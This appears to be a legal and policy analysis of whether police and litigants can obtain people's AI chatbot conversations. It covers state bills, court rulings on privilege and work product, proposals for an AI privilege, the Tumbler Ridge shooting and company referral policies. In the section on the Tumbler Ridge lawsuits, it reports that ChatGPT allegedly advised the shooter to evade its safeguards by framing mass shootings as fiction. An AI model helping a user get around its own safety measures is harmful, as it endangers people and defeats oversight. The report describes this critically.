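Chatbots were among the most popular subjects for state legislators in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year. Few of them concern the police. The Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) describes data provisions that range from encrypting data and collecting less of it to bans on selling chat logs or using them for advertising. Ofonagoro's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026) reports a federal proposal from June that would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems.

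California led on e-book privacy but has not yet done so on chatbots. The law firm Wiley's review of the legislative session that ended in August, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), lists bills on customer-service bots, toys that contain chatbots and the sale of sensitive personal information, but none on government demands for chatbot conversations. One of the listed bills, which adds protections for children who use companion chatbots, became law on 10 September (CalMatters, 2026).

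*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is the main proposal on government access. It is a model bill for state legislators to adapt, from three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay. It would bar government entities from compelling a chatbot provider to produce chat logs "except as pursuant to a wiretap warrant", and it leaves each state to insert its own wiretap standard.

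Applying the federal wiretap standard to saved chats would set a high bar. The wiretap statute requires investigators to have probable cause concerning one of a list of crimes, and to show that ordinary methods have failed, are too dangerous or are unlikely to work. The second requirement is much like California's rule about less intrusive means. But wiretap law covers listening to conversations as they happen, so a legislature would have to decide how its time limits apply to a chat that ended months ago.

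The model bill also has gaps that the Reader Privacy Act doesn't. Its summary says companies will not give police access to chats without the proper warrant, but the clause restricts only what the government may compel, so a company could choose to hand over a conversation without breaching it. The bill also doesn't provide for notice to the user or a hearing for the provider. It does limit how long companies may keep chat logs, though only to ten years, while the Reader Privacy Act sets no limit for book records.

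Members of Congress introduced a federal version, the People-First Chatbot Act, on 9 July 2026. EPIC (2026) says it would prevent companies from giving law enforcement access to chat logs without a warrant. This sounds like an ordinary warrant requirement, and it would apply to the companies themselves. In New Jersey, an Assembly committee approved a bill based on the model on 19 October. Among that bill's privacy protections, EPIC highlights limits on training, advertising and profiling.

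The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have made a person's communication with an AI privileged if the same communication with a human professional would have been. The House passed it 53 to 4 in February, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026). News From The States reported that its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, argued that the technology changes too fast for legislators and that the bill would let courts develop the rules case by case. A Senate committee held the bill in March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from 14 June. None of these proposals on government access has become law.

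### Which conversations to cover

Such a law has to define which conversations it covers, and the bills show the problems with each approach.

The model bill defines a chatbot by how it behaves, as any automated system that generates information "in a manner that simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation". This definition would cover all three of the Californian user's requests, a complaint to an airline's customer-service bot and, arguably, a conversation with a video game character. The clause would not apply if Maya had typed the same question into an ordinary search engine.

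Companion chatbot laws use narrower definitions aimed at products that imitate friendship, so they can miss the conversations that matter most here, such as someone using a general assistant for research. They can also cover products they weren't aimed at. *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that a company that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty could be regulated as a provider of companions.

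Arizona's test depends on what the conversation is about. Maya's medical question might have passed, while the novel would have failed. The letter to the landlord would have passed only if it amounted to asking for legal advice. But someone has to read a conversation to find out whether the law protects it, and if that person is a detective, the protection comes too late. A judge could read it first only if the provider refused to give it to the police until then.

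Companies have strong reasons to fight over the wording. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that tech companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Business groups also object that definitions are too broad, as the Business Council of New York State did over a bill on children's use of chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

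Much of this conflict arises because the same definition decides who must post warnings, carry out safety assessments and pay damages. A broad definition is expensive for an airline if it brings monthly risk assessments, as the model bill's would, but costs almost nothing if the only consequence is that police need a judge's approval to read customers' chats. Legislators who want to protect conversations from government demands would do better to put that rule in a separate bill with a broad definition of a chatbot.

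## The view that conversations with AI should be privileged

Arizona's failed bill would have protected some conversations even against a warrant. Under a warrant rule, once the detective has persuaded a judge that Maya's conversation probably contains evidence of a crime, he can read it and prosecutors can show it to a jury. A privilege can bar that use altogether. If Maya had told a lawyer about the pills to get legal advice, prosecutors could not use what she said unless she waived the privilege or an exception applied.

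The prosecution of Bradley Heppner, a Texas financial executive, involved both protections. FBI agents searched his home under a warrant that his lawyers did not challenge, and took about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers said the documents were privileged, and the government agreed to set them aside unread until a judge decided.

### The case for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege". According to *AI Privilege*, a summary of the debate by the think tank International Center for Law & Economics, he argues that people often confide in AI services much as they do in doctors, lawyers and therapists. Ordinary AI chats get no comparable protection.

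Theodore Christakis, who teaches law in Grenoble, writes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) that millions of people already use chatbots as substitutes for protected relationships. He points out that they discuss symptoms, medication and grief with products that feel private but are not bound by professional secrecy. Maya, for example, asked ChatGPT what she might otherwise have asked a doctor on call.

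The law professor Ira Robbins opposes a privilege for conversations with AI. He argues that established privileges protect relationships with professionals who owe duties to the people they serve and are held accountable if they break them. OpenAI, by contrast, has no professional licence that could be revoked. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that intimacy has never been enough to make a communication privileged, since courts can order people to produce their diaries and to repeat what friends told them.

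The usual justification for privileges is also hard to apply to chatbots. When the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapists in Jaffee v. Redmond (1996), it reasoned that patients who feared disclosure would not speak freely. Courts would therefore lose little evidence by protecting the conversations, since much of it would not exist without protection. But people already confide in chatbots without a privilege, so a new one would deprive courts of evidence that exists now. The best reply is that many users don't understand the privacy risks and may say less once they do. Christakis cites a study in which 76 per cent of participants lacked a basic understanding of those risks.

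### United States v. Heppner

Heppner was chairman of GWG Holdings, which went bankrupt in 2022 and left thousands of small investors with worthless bonds. In 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. He typed in some things his lawyers had told him, and later gave the lawyers the reports. They conceded that they had not asked him to use Claude.

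In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff said on 10 February that he was "not seeing remotely any basis" for attorney-client privilege, the ABA Journal reported. He gave written reasons a week later. Attorney-client privilege covers communications that are between a client and a lawyer, are kept confidential, and are made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of these conditions and probably all three.

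He wrote that Claude is not a lawyer and that this alone defeated the claim. Some commentators had compared typing into Claude to using an online word processor, but he answered that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either.

He also held that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others, even without a subpoena. For the same reason, he found that Heppner had waived any privilege in the legal advice he typed in.

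The third condition, the purpose of obtaining legal advice, was a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. Rakoff thought it mattered only whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which says it doesn't give any. When prosecutors asked Claude, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This reasoning is the weakest part of the opinion, because people often want legal advice from a source that tells them to see a lawyer. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as a professional they had brought in to help would.

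That left the work product doctrine, a separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit or prosecution. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has described it as protecting what lawyers prepare or ask others to prepare. Heppner had acted on his own. His reports later affected his lawyers' strategy but did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them, so the doctrine did not apply.

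Bridget Mary McCormack and Shlomo Klapper argue in a published critique that Rakoff treated a piece of software as a person. McCormack is a former chief justice of Michigan, and Klapper runs a company that makes AI for courts and once worked at the firm that defended Heppner. In their view, sharing a secret with a third party ends the privilege because the third party might testify, have to produce the information, or choose to pass it on, and Claude poses none of these risks. They add that ordinary cloud services reserve similar rights over customers' data, and that courts have not held that this destroys confidentiality.

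Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, accept the point about cloud services but reply that a model trained on users' chats could, in rare cases, reproduce distinctive passages for someone else. A simpler reply is that Anthropic holds the log and a court can order the company to hand it over, whatever Claude can do. But the critics are right about the privacy policy. Rakoff did not need to rely on it, because the absence of a lawyer had already settled the claim, and relying on it would put confidential material in many ordinary online services at risk.

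Rakoff ruled that the documents were not privileged but suggested that using them at trial could cause problems, according to Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* (2026). In May a jury convicted Heppner on four counts, including securities fraud. In October the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal, according to Kelly's *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (2026). If he challenges the privilege ruling on his Claude documents, the Second Circuit could be the first federal appeals court to consider the question.

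### People who act as their own lawyers

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination, and had been representing herself since her lawyers withdrew. Gilbarco asked for everything about her use of AI tools in the case.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused Gilbarco's request for material that Warner had typed into ChatGPT. He found that the request came too late, that the material had little relevance, and that it was in any event work product. A client can lose attorney-client privilege by telling almost any outsider, but a party loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to let an opponent see it. Patti reasoned that typing into ChatGPT did neither, because AI programs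 are "tools, not persons". In the same order he denied access to Gilbarco's internal investigation reports, telling both sides that he would protect their thinking about the case.

In March a magistrate judge in Colorado, Maritza Dominguez Braswell, developed the argument in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026). Archie Morgan, also representing himself in a discrimination suit, had apparently put confidential documents from his former employer, V2X, into an AI tool, and V2X wanted to know which tool. The judge began with the federal civil rule on work product, which covers material prepared by or for a "party" and, since a 1970 amendment, extends beyond lawyers' work. She thought AI might for the first time let people without lawyers manage the roles of party and advocate together, and that denying them protection would put them at a further disadvantage.

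She also disagreed with Rakoff about privacy. Citing the Warshak and Carpenter rulings on email and phone location records, she wrote that people do not give up all privacy when they send information through a company's systems. In her view, the case for privacy is stronger for chatbots than for email because their makers design them to encourage users to confide in them. She still required Morgan to name the tool he used, since the name would reveal nothing about his strategy. She also barred both sides from putting confidential documents into any AI service unless its provider had promised by contract not to train on them and to limit their disclosure to others. She acknowledged that this ruled out most free and cheap tools.

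The Nassau County case in New York is more relevant to government access because the subpoena went to the AI provider. Alpha Tech Lending's founder and others were suing its former president, John Recchio, who represented himself. They subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and replies behind his court filings, and for every conversation in his account that mentioned them, the company or the dispute. On 4 June, in *Assini v Hayward* (2026), Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena, adopting Dominguez Braswell's reasoning. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they intended to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

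### What separates the rulings

None of these judges extended attorney-client privilege to conversations with a chatbot. The users who won did so under the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a case, whoever or whatever helped prepare it. This protection is weaker than privilege because an opponent can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere.

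Whether the user had a lawyer seems to explain the rest of the difference between the rulings, and Dominguez Braswell relied on that distinction. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, whereas a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. A Texas ruling complicates this explanation, because on 3 June Judge Grant Dorfman protected the ChatGPT conversations of a principal of Tate Group Automotive even though the company had lawyers, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026).

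| User | Had a lawyer | Who wanted the material, and from whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heppner | Yes | Prosecutors, from papers the FBI took at his home | Not protected |
| Warner | No | Her former employer, from her | Protected |
| Morgan | No | His former employer, from him | Protected, but he had to name the tool |
| Recchio | No | Alpha Tech Lending's side, from OpenAI | Subpoena quashed |
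| Tate Group | Yes | The opposing companies, from Tate Group | Chats protected, but not the documents fed into them |

The wording of the rules explains the pattern better. The Texas rule and the federal civil rule both cover what a party prepares for itself, while the Second Circuit's standard for criminal cases centres on lawyers. Langan and colleagues defend Rakoff by arguing that a trial judge could not depart from that standard.

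This matters for government access because Heppner's is the only one of the five cases in which the government wanted the material. Someone under investigation without a lawyer could argue that she, like Morgan, is her own advocate. Prosecutors would reply that Dominguez Braswell also distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal. By late July no federal appeals court had settled the disagreement.

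None of these rulings would help Maya. She was worried about her heart and wasn't preparing for a lawsuit, so her conversation isn't work product, and she wasn't talking to a lawyer or doctor. A legislature or court would have to create a new privilege to protect it.

### How far a privilege should reach

A privilege for every conversation would cover recipes and spreadsheets. It would also encourage what the International Center for Law & Economics calls "privilege laundering", in which people run ordinary documents through an assistant to hide them from a court. Arizona's bill avoided this by protecting a conversation only if it would have been privileged with a human professional, but that test protects less than people might expect. Federal courts recognise no general privilege between doctor and patient, so Maya's question would have been unprotected in a federal prosecution even if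 she had asked a doctor. Ohio, like most states, has a statute that would help her in a state court. Conversations with human therapists can also be disclosed. In the order protecting Warner's work with ChatGPT, Patti required her to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor.

Assistants also create records that have no equivalent in a consulting room. A single thread may hold a medical question, a shopping list and a message asking a friend for more pills. The assistant may have stored a summary of the thread or acted on it by booking an appointment. A judge would have to read all of this to separate the privileged parts from the rest.

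The privilege would presumably belong to the user, as attorney-client privilege belongs to the client. Maya could then object to prosecutors using the conversation at her friend's trial. Under the Fourth Amendment, neither she nor the friend could have it excluded there, even if the search of her account was unlawful. But to object, she would have to know about the demand. Heppner's lawyers could list the documents they wanted to protect because agents had taken them from his house. The lawyers for Kim, the securities fraud defendant whose ChatGPT records prosecutors demanded from OpenAI, also knew about the demand. If a court forbade OpenAI to tell Maya, only OpenAI could raise the objection, so the law would have to require it to do so.

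A client who asks a lawyer for help with a future crime or fraud loses the privilege for that conversation. Under United States v. Zolin (1989), a judge may privately review the disputed material if there is a factual basis for suspecting this. The same exception would work for a person who asks a chatbot to help write a fraudulent prospectus. Preventing the crime is harder, because legislators would need a separate rule on when a provider may report a conversation. A privilege is a rule of evidence, which governs what a court may hear and does not by itself stop a company from reading or reporting conversations.

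OpenAI also has its own interest in the proposal. In the copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered it to produce millions of de-identified conversations, most of them from people unconnected to the dispute. If the conversations had been privileged, OpenAI might have had a reason to refuse. With the privilege in place, newspapers would lose evidence of copying, and so would families trying to show that a chatbot regularly gave dangerous advice. Users could waive the privilege for their own chats, but nobody could collect waivers from millions of strangers. A better rule would bar the use of conversations against the users who had them but let courts examine de-identified ones in suits against the provider.

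The hardest problem for supporters of a privilege is the companies' own use of the chats. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements on its free and cheapest plans in the United States. Christakis reports that the company personalises these advertisements by default, drawing on past chats if the user has memory switched on. It is difficult to argue that a jury must never see a conversation that the company may use to choose an advertisement. A credible privilege might therefore have to apply only where the law forbids the provider to look at the conversation or its systems make that impossible.

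### Sealed Mode

Christakis would start with the design of the systems. He compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found, as King and colleagues did, that training on chats is the default. All five providers also reserve the right to have people read them. He proposes a clearly labelled option for sensitive subjects, such as "Health & Wellbeing – Sealed Mode". Conversations there would not be used for training or advertising. The provider would keep them only briefly, separate any personalisation from the rest of the account, and let as few people as possible see them. Encryption would enforce some of these limits, so users would not have to rely entirely on a company's promise. He thinks warnings against sharing sensitive information are inadequate while the product still encourages people to share it.

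If Maya had used such a mode, the detective might have found nothing at OpenAI to demand, with or without a warrant. The technology partly exists. A provider can process a conversation inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's operator. The proposal's main advantage over a privilege is that it needs no new law, but it could also strengthen the case for a privilege. Verifiable limits on access would answer Rakoff's objection that Anthropic's users had no reason to expect confidentiality, though not his objection that Claude isn't a lawyer.

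Sealed Mode would protect only what the company holds, however. It would not have helped Heppner, because agents found his documents at home, and Maya's phone would still hold whatever she had saved. Information that an assistant sends to a clinic's booking system also leaves the sealed environment. A company could later weaken the mode, for commercial reasons or under government pressure. Christakis wants his recommendations to preserve safety monitoring, so software, and occasionally a person, would probably still have to examine conversations that looked dangerous. The government could then demand any copies the company kept for that purpose.

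## The view that companies should report dangerous conversations

Warrants, hearings and privileges govern what happens when police ask for a conversation. Police ask only when they already suspect someone, but a person planning an attack may have told nobody except a chatbot, leaving the provider with the only warning. People who favour reporting argue that the company should then call the police, as a neighbour would, and that keeping quiet to respect the user's privacy can lead to deaths. Researchers call this a proactive referral. A school shooting in Canada turned the argument into a political demand.

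### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. She also injured 27 people.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. Its software had flagged the account and about a dozen employees had reviewed it. Some of them recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found a second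 account of hers that its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave that account to the police.

The case is good evidence that the threshold for reporting matters. People at OpenAI had already read these conversations and argued about them, so the company did not need better software to find them. The case is weaker evidence that a referral would have saved anyone. Banning the account did not prevent the shooting, and nobody knows what the police would have done if they had heard about the account eight months earlier.

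O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria. It can now refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time, and would refer the June 2025 account if it found that account today. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to get better at detecting banned users who come back. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, had called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. He called the changes "cold comfort" to those affected, The Logic reported. In April Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

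O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so OpenAI may have relaxed its threshold before the shooting without rechecking the accounts it had already closed. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon said the company would now recheck old cases, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

### The lawsuits and the sealed chat logs

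Survivors, victims' families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI for negligence in federal court in California. The suits concern ChatGPT's responses to the shooter as well as OpenAI's failure to inform the police. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

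OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the chat logs secret. They cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation in Canada and the Stored Communications Act. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three grounds. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, though the motions had been pending for at least a month. OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Corley also thought a blanket seal made little sense when the press had already published many of the exchanges.

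She allowed the parties to withhold only the passages giving tactical advice on explosives and other weapons. The plaintiffs also wanted to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, but she refused because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. The logs became public on 8 December. According to *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026), they show the shooter moving from violent fantasies to discussing attacks on real places. Much may depend on how far the shooter had moved in that direction when OpenAI's staff read the conversations from the first account.

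### What the law allows and what it requires

The Stored Communications Act generally bars the companies it covers from voluntarily handing over customers' messages. Under its emergency exception, a provider may give the government communications relating to an emergency if it believes in good faith that danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. Police rely on this exception when they ask for a chat log without a court order, but a company can also use it without being asked. Another exception covers content that a provider obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime, though a company that scans for threats would have difficulty showing that it found the content inadvertently.

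These exceptions permit a referral without requiring one. Reporting is compulsory, however, when a provider knows of apparent child sexual abuse material, whether or not anyone is in immediate danger. The provider's report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. It may file several reports about one user or one image, and it adds supplementary reports later, so the total is not a count of offenders.

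Supporters of a duty to report violence can point to this law as a precedent, but the comparison is limited. Possessing the images is a crime, whereas writing about violence usually isn't, and a reviewer can recognise an illegal image more easily than a sincere threat. Even for images, a 2024 Stanford study of the reporting system found poor-quality reports and overloaded police.

### When a company's scan becomes a government search

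The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. Under the private-search rule, if a company looks through a customer's things on its own initiative and calls the police, officers can look at what the company has already seen without a warrant. The leading case is United States v. Jacobsen (1984), in which Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents.

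Without a warrant, officers can't search further than the company did. In United States v. Ackerman (2016), AOL's software recognised one of four images attached to an email and stopped the message. An analyst at NCMEC then opened the email and looked at all four. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, wrote that this was a search, because NCMEC was acting for the government and had seen more than AOL had. Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files that only software has examined. In United States v. Wilson (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that police needed one to open images that Google had matched to known ones without any employee viewing them. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed police to open such files without a warrant.

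Software that flags a conversation as threatening makes a prediction, which is less certain than matching a copy of a known image. So police would have a weak legal argument for opening a flagged chat without a warrant if no employee had read it. If an employee had read it first, police could probably read the same pages without a warrant. Human review protects users from the software's mistakes but also makes it easier for police to read their chats.

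The Fourth Amendment restricts a private company's searches when the company acts as the government's agent. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court treated railway companies' drug and alcohol tests as government searches, including tests that federal regulations authorised but did not compel, because the government had done so much to encourage them. Congress avoided this problem for child abuse material by requiring providers to report what they find while stating that they have no duty to look. If a law made AI companies scan every conversation for threats, a court might treat the scanning as a warrantless search of every user and exclude the evidence. A duty to report only what a company happens to find is legally safer, but it gives an advantage to companies that avoid looking.

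### What six companies promise

American companies therefore set their own rules for referrals. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines those rules as they stood in October 2026. It draws eight criteria from the norms for breaking confidentiality in counselling, private messages and online posts. Three of the researchers read 27 public documents from six companies and independently judged each company on eight points. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments, and they settled the rest by majority.

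| Company | Grounds for passing on a conversation unasked | What it may pass on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others; its privacy policy adds broader grounds | Personal data, including use of its services |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or customers | "Limited information" |
| Meta | A list that includes risk of death, fraud and protecting its property | Unspecified information |
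| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property; its terms also allow reports at its sole discretion | Prompts, replies, actions and other information |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Personal information |
| xAI | Protecting rights, property or anyone's personal safety | Prompts and replies |

Only OpenAI says that people decide whether to refer a case to the police. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a smaller number of cases go to a deeper investigation before the company calls the police. OpenAI is also the only one of the six companies to rule out sending self-harm cases to law enforcement, which it did in an August 2025 notice. None of the six discloses which facts lead to a referral, requires an identifiable target or promises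 to tell the user afterwards.

OpenAI's narrow rule is also uncertain, because its later privacy policy lets it share data with governments to protect its property, or when it decides that someone has broken the law. Under the safety notice, Maya's chat about the pills would stay private because she threatened nobody, but under the privacy policy OpenAI could tell the police that her friend was handing out prescription drugs. The company does not say which document takes precedence, and Cheon and colleagues had to assume that the safety notice did.

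They conclude that a referral is justified only if a person has judged, from facts in the conversation, that there is a serious risk to someone's life or physical safety. Normally the danger should also be imminent and the target identifiable. They would allow an exception for concrete preparations, such as buying a gun for an attack with no set date. The company should publish these conditions and hand over only what the police need to prevent the harm.

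The study covers only what companies publish, so it can't show whether their staff apply stricter rules in private. The researchers also start from the principle that conversations are private and that companies must justify any exception. Someone who starts from public safety could see the same vague policies as leaving necessary room for judgment. But the vagueness doesn't help safety much either, since the public can't tell from OpenAI's published criteria whether its staff would catch the next case.

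### The therapist's duty

Therapists faced this problem before AI companies did. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

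The duty in the case was to protect the person in danger. People often cite the case in support of calling the police, but the psychologist had done that and it hadn't worked. The duty is also narrower than many supporters of AI reporting would like. Under the statute California later passed, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's revised criteria go further because they don't require a user to mention a target.

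A therapist also has better information, because she has met the patient and can ask what he meant, and she can arrange treatment or a hospital bed. An OpenAI reviewer has a transcript from a stranger, who may be a novelist or a teenager showing off. This difference is a reason to narrow the company's duty, but not to eliminate it. The reviewers of Van Rootselaar's account knew enough to disagree about calling the police. The law professor Anat Lior has proposed a limited duty to warn or protect, which courts would apply case by case. In another suit, over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

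### Canada's bill

On 10 June 2026, the Canadian government responded to the demand for rules by introducing Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act*. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The company would also have to give a new regulator a safety plan that includes its criteria, if it has any, for notifying the police about the most serious risks to other people.

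That last condition means the bill would not require a company to report anyone. The bill is closer to what the Canadian law professor Michael Geist proposed before the government drafted it. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argued that companies should publish their referral standards and yearly totals, and that government should set uniform standards only if the published ones turned out to be too strict. He warned that a duty to report users' private writing would logically extend to email and cloud documents.

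Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, thinks the bill would have much the same effect as a duty to report. He argues in the Epoch Times that vague obligations and heavy fines will push companies to monitor everyone and send doubtful cases to the police. Fines could reach 5 per cent of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). Neilson is right about monitoring, because a service can't interrupt a dangerous conversation without checking for one. His prediction about police reports is more speculative, since companies would only have to describe their criteria for making them. The bill needs further votes in both houses of Parliament, and the regulations that would fill in its details don't exist yet.

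### False alarms, judges and people in crisis

Attackers are rare, so even accurate software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 500 million people use an assistant and 100 of them are planning an attack. Software that catches 99 of the 100, and wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand, will flag about 500,000 innocent people. If staff clear 99 per cent of those, the company will still report 5,000 innocent people to the police, about 50 for each attacker. These figures are invented, but real software and staff would have to be extraordinarily accurate to avoid the problem.

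Supporters of reporting can answer that preventing a school shooting is worth a needless police visit. That is persuasive if the police apologize and leave, but a visit can also end in arrest. In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. She said she had used Claude as a diary, according to the news site Cybernews. The referral is easy to defend because she had named a target and a weapon, but charging her is harder to defend because some threat laws apply only if the writer sent the threat to another person or put it where someone could see it.

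No judge took part in the decision to pass on her messages. Anthropic's employees formed the suspicion and supplied the evidence. This matters less in a real emergency, because police can already act without a warrant to save a life, but afterwards there is time to involve a judge. Cheon and colleagues propose that the company send only the threat and the details needed to identify the user. Police would need a court order or warrant for the rest of the account, and a judge would have to approve any attempt to punish the user for the conversation itself, though police could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes. This would keep most of the benefit of a referral while limiting its use as a way to avoid getting a warrant.

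Sending police to someone in a mental-health crisis can make things worse. Cheon and colleagues cite research warning that automated suicide detection can lead to confrontations with police and unnecessary hospital admissions, and they recommend sending self-harm cases to crisis services instead. If Maya had typed that she had swallowed the whole bottle, she would have needed an ambulance rather than the detective. But some people are a danger to both themselves and others. Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. A company that never referred suicidal users to police would miss such cases, so staff have to assess the danger to others separately.

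The remaining worry is that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think the company may call the police. The evidence that surveillance silences people comes mostly from other settings, but if it happened here it would harm safety as well as privacy. Someone frightened by her own thoughts of hurting her family might say nothing, and then no one could steer her towards help or notice if the thoughts became a plan. Therapists deal with this by explaining the limits of confidentiality at the start, and patients still come. AI companies could show a similar explanation on screen when a conversation turns to violence. OpenAI already does something like this for self-harm. Adults can name a trusted contact, and if the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify that person. A trained reviewer checks the case before the company notifies the contact,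 who doesn't see the chat.

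## Whether the Stored Communications Act covers AI assistants

The Stored Communications Act limits what OpenAI may volunteer to the police and what the detective may demand from it. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI can disclose Maya's conversation only in the circumstances the Act lists, whatever the courts decide about the Fourth Amendment. Most lawyers who have written on the question think the Act covers ChatGPT. But Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026), an article for litigators, found no reported decision on whether a conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication. And when OpenAI relied on the Act in the Tumbler Ridge suits, Judge Corley said the company had not shown that the Act applies.

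### What worried Congress in 1986

In 1986, email users dialled in and downloaded their messages, because the service might delete anything left on its computers for more than a month or so. Businesses had begun to keep records on other companies' computers. The Senate Judiciary Committee feared that courts would extend Miller, the bank records case, to computer data. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee warned in its report that data under an outside operator's control "may be subject to no constitutional privacy protection". Lawmakers also worried that people would avoid new services they couldn't trust, and that companies would then stop inventing them.

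The Act applies to two kinds of company, and one company can be both. An electronic communication service gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". Email is the standard example. A remote computing service is "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over a communications network. In 1986, the providers were firms that stored records for hospitals and businesses or ran calculations that those customers couldn't run themselves. Cloud storage is the closest modern equivalent.

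### What a covered company may not disclose

Section 2702 forbids companies that offer either service to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone, including private litigants and newspapers. Under the listed exceptions, a company may give a message to its intended recipient, or disclose it with the consent of the sender or recipient, when necessary to run the service, in an emergency, or in response to government demands that section 2703 authorises. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, point out that Congress wrote down even exceptions that seem too obvious to need stating, which suggests that it meant the list to be complete. Account data gets less protection, because a company may give it to private parties, though not to the government without legal process or an exception.

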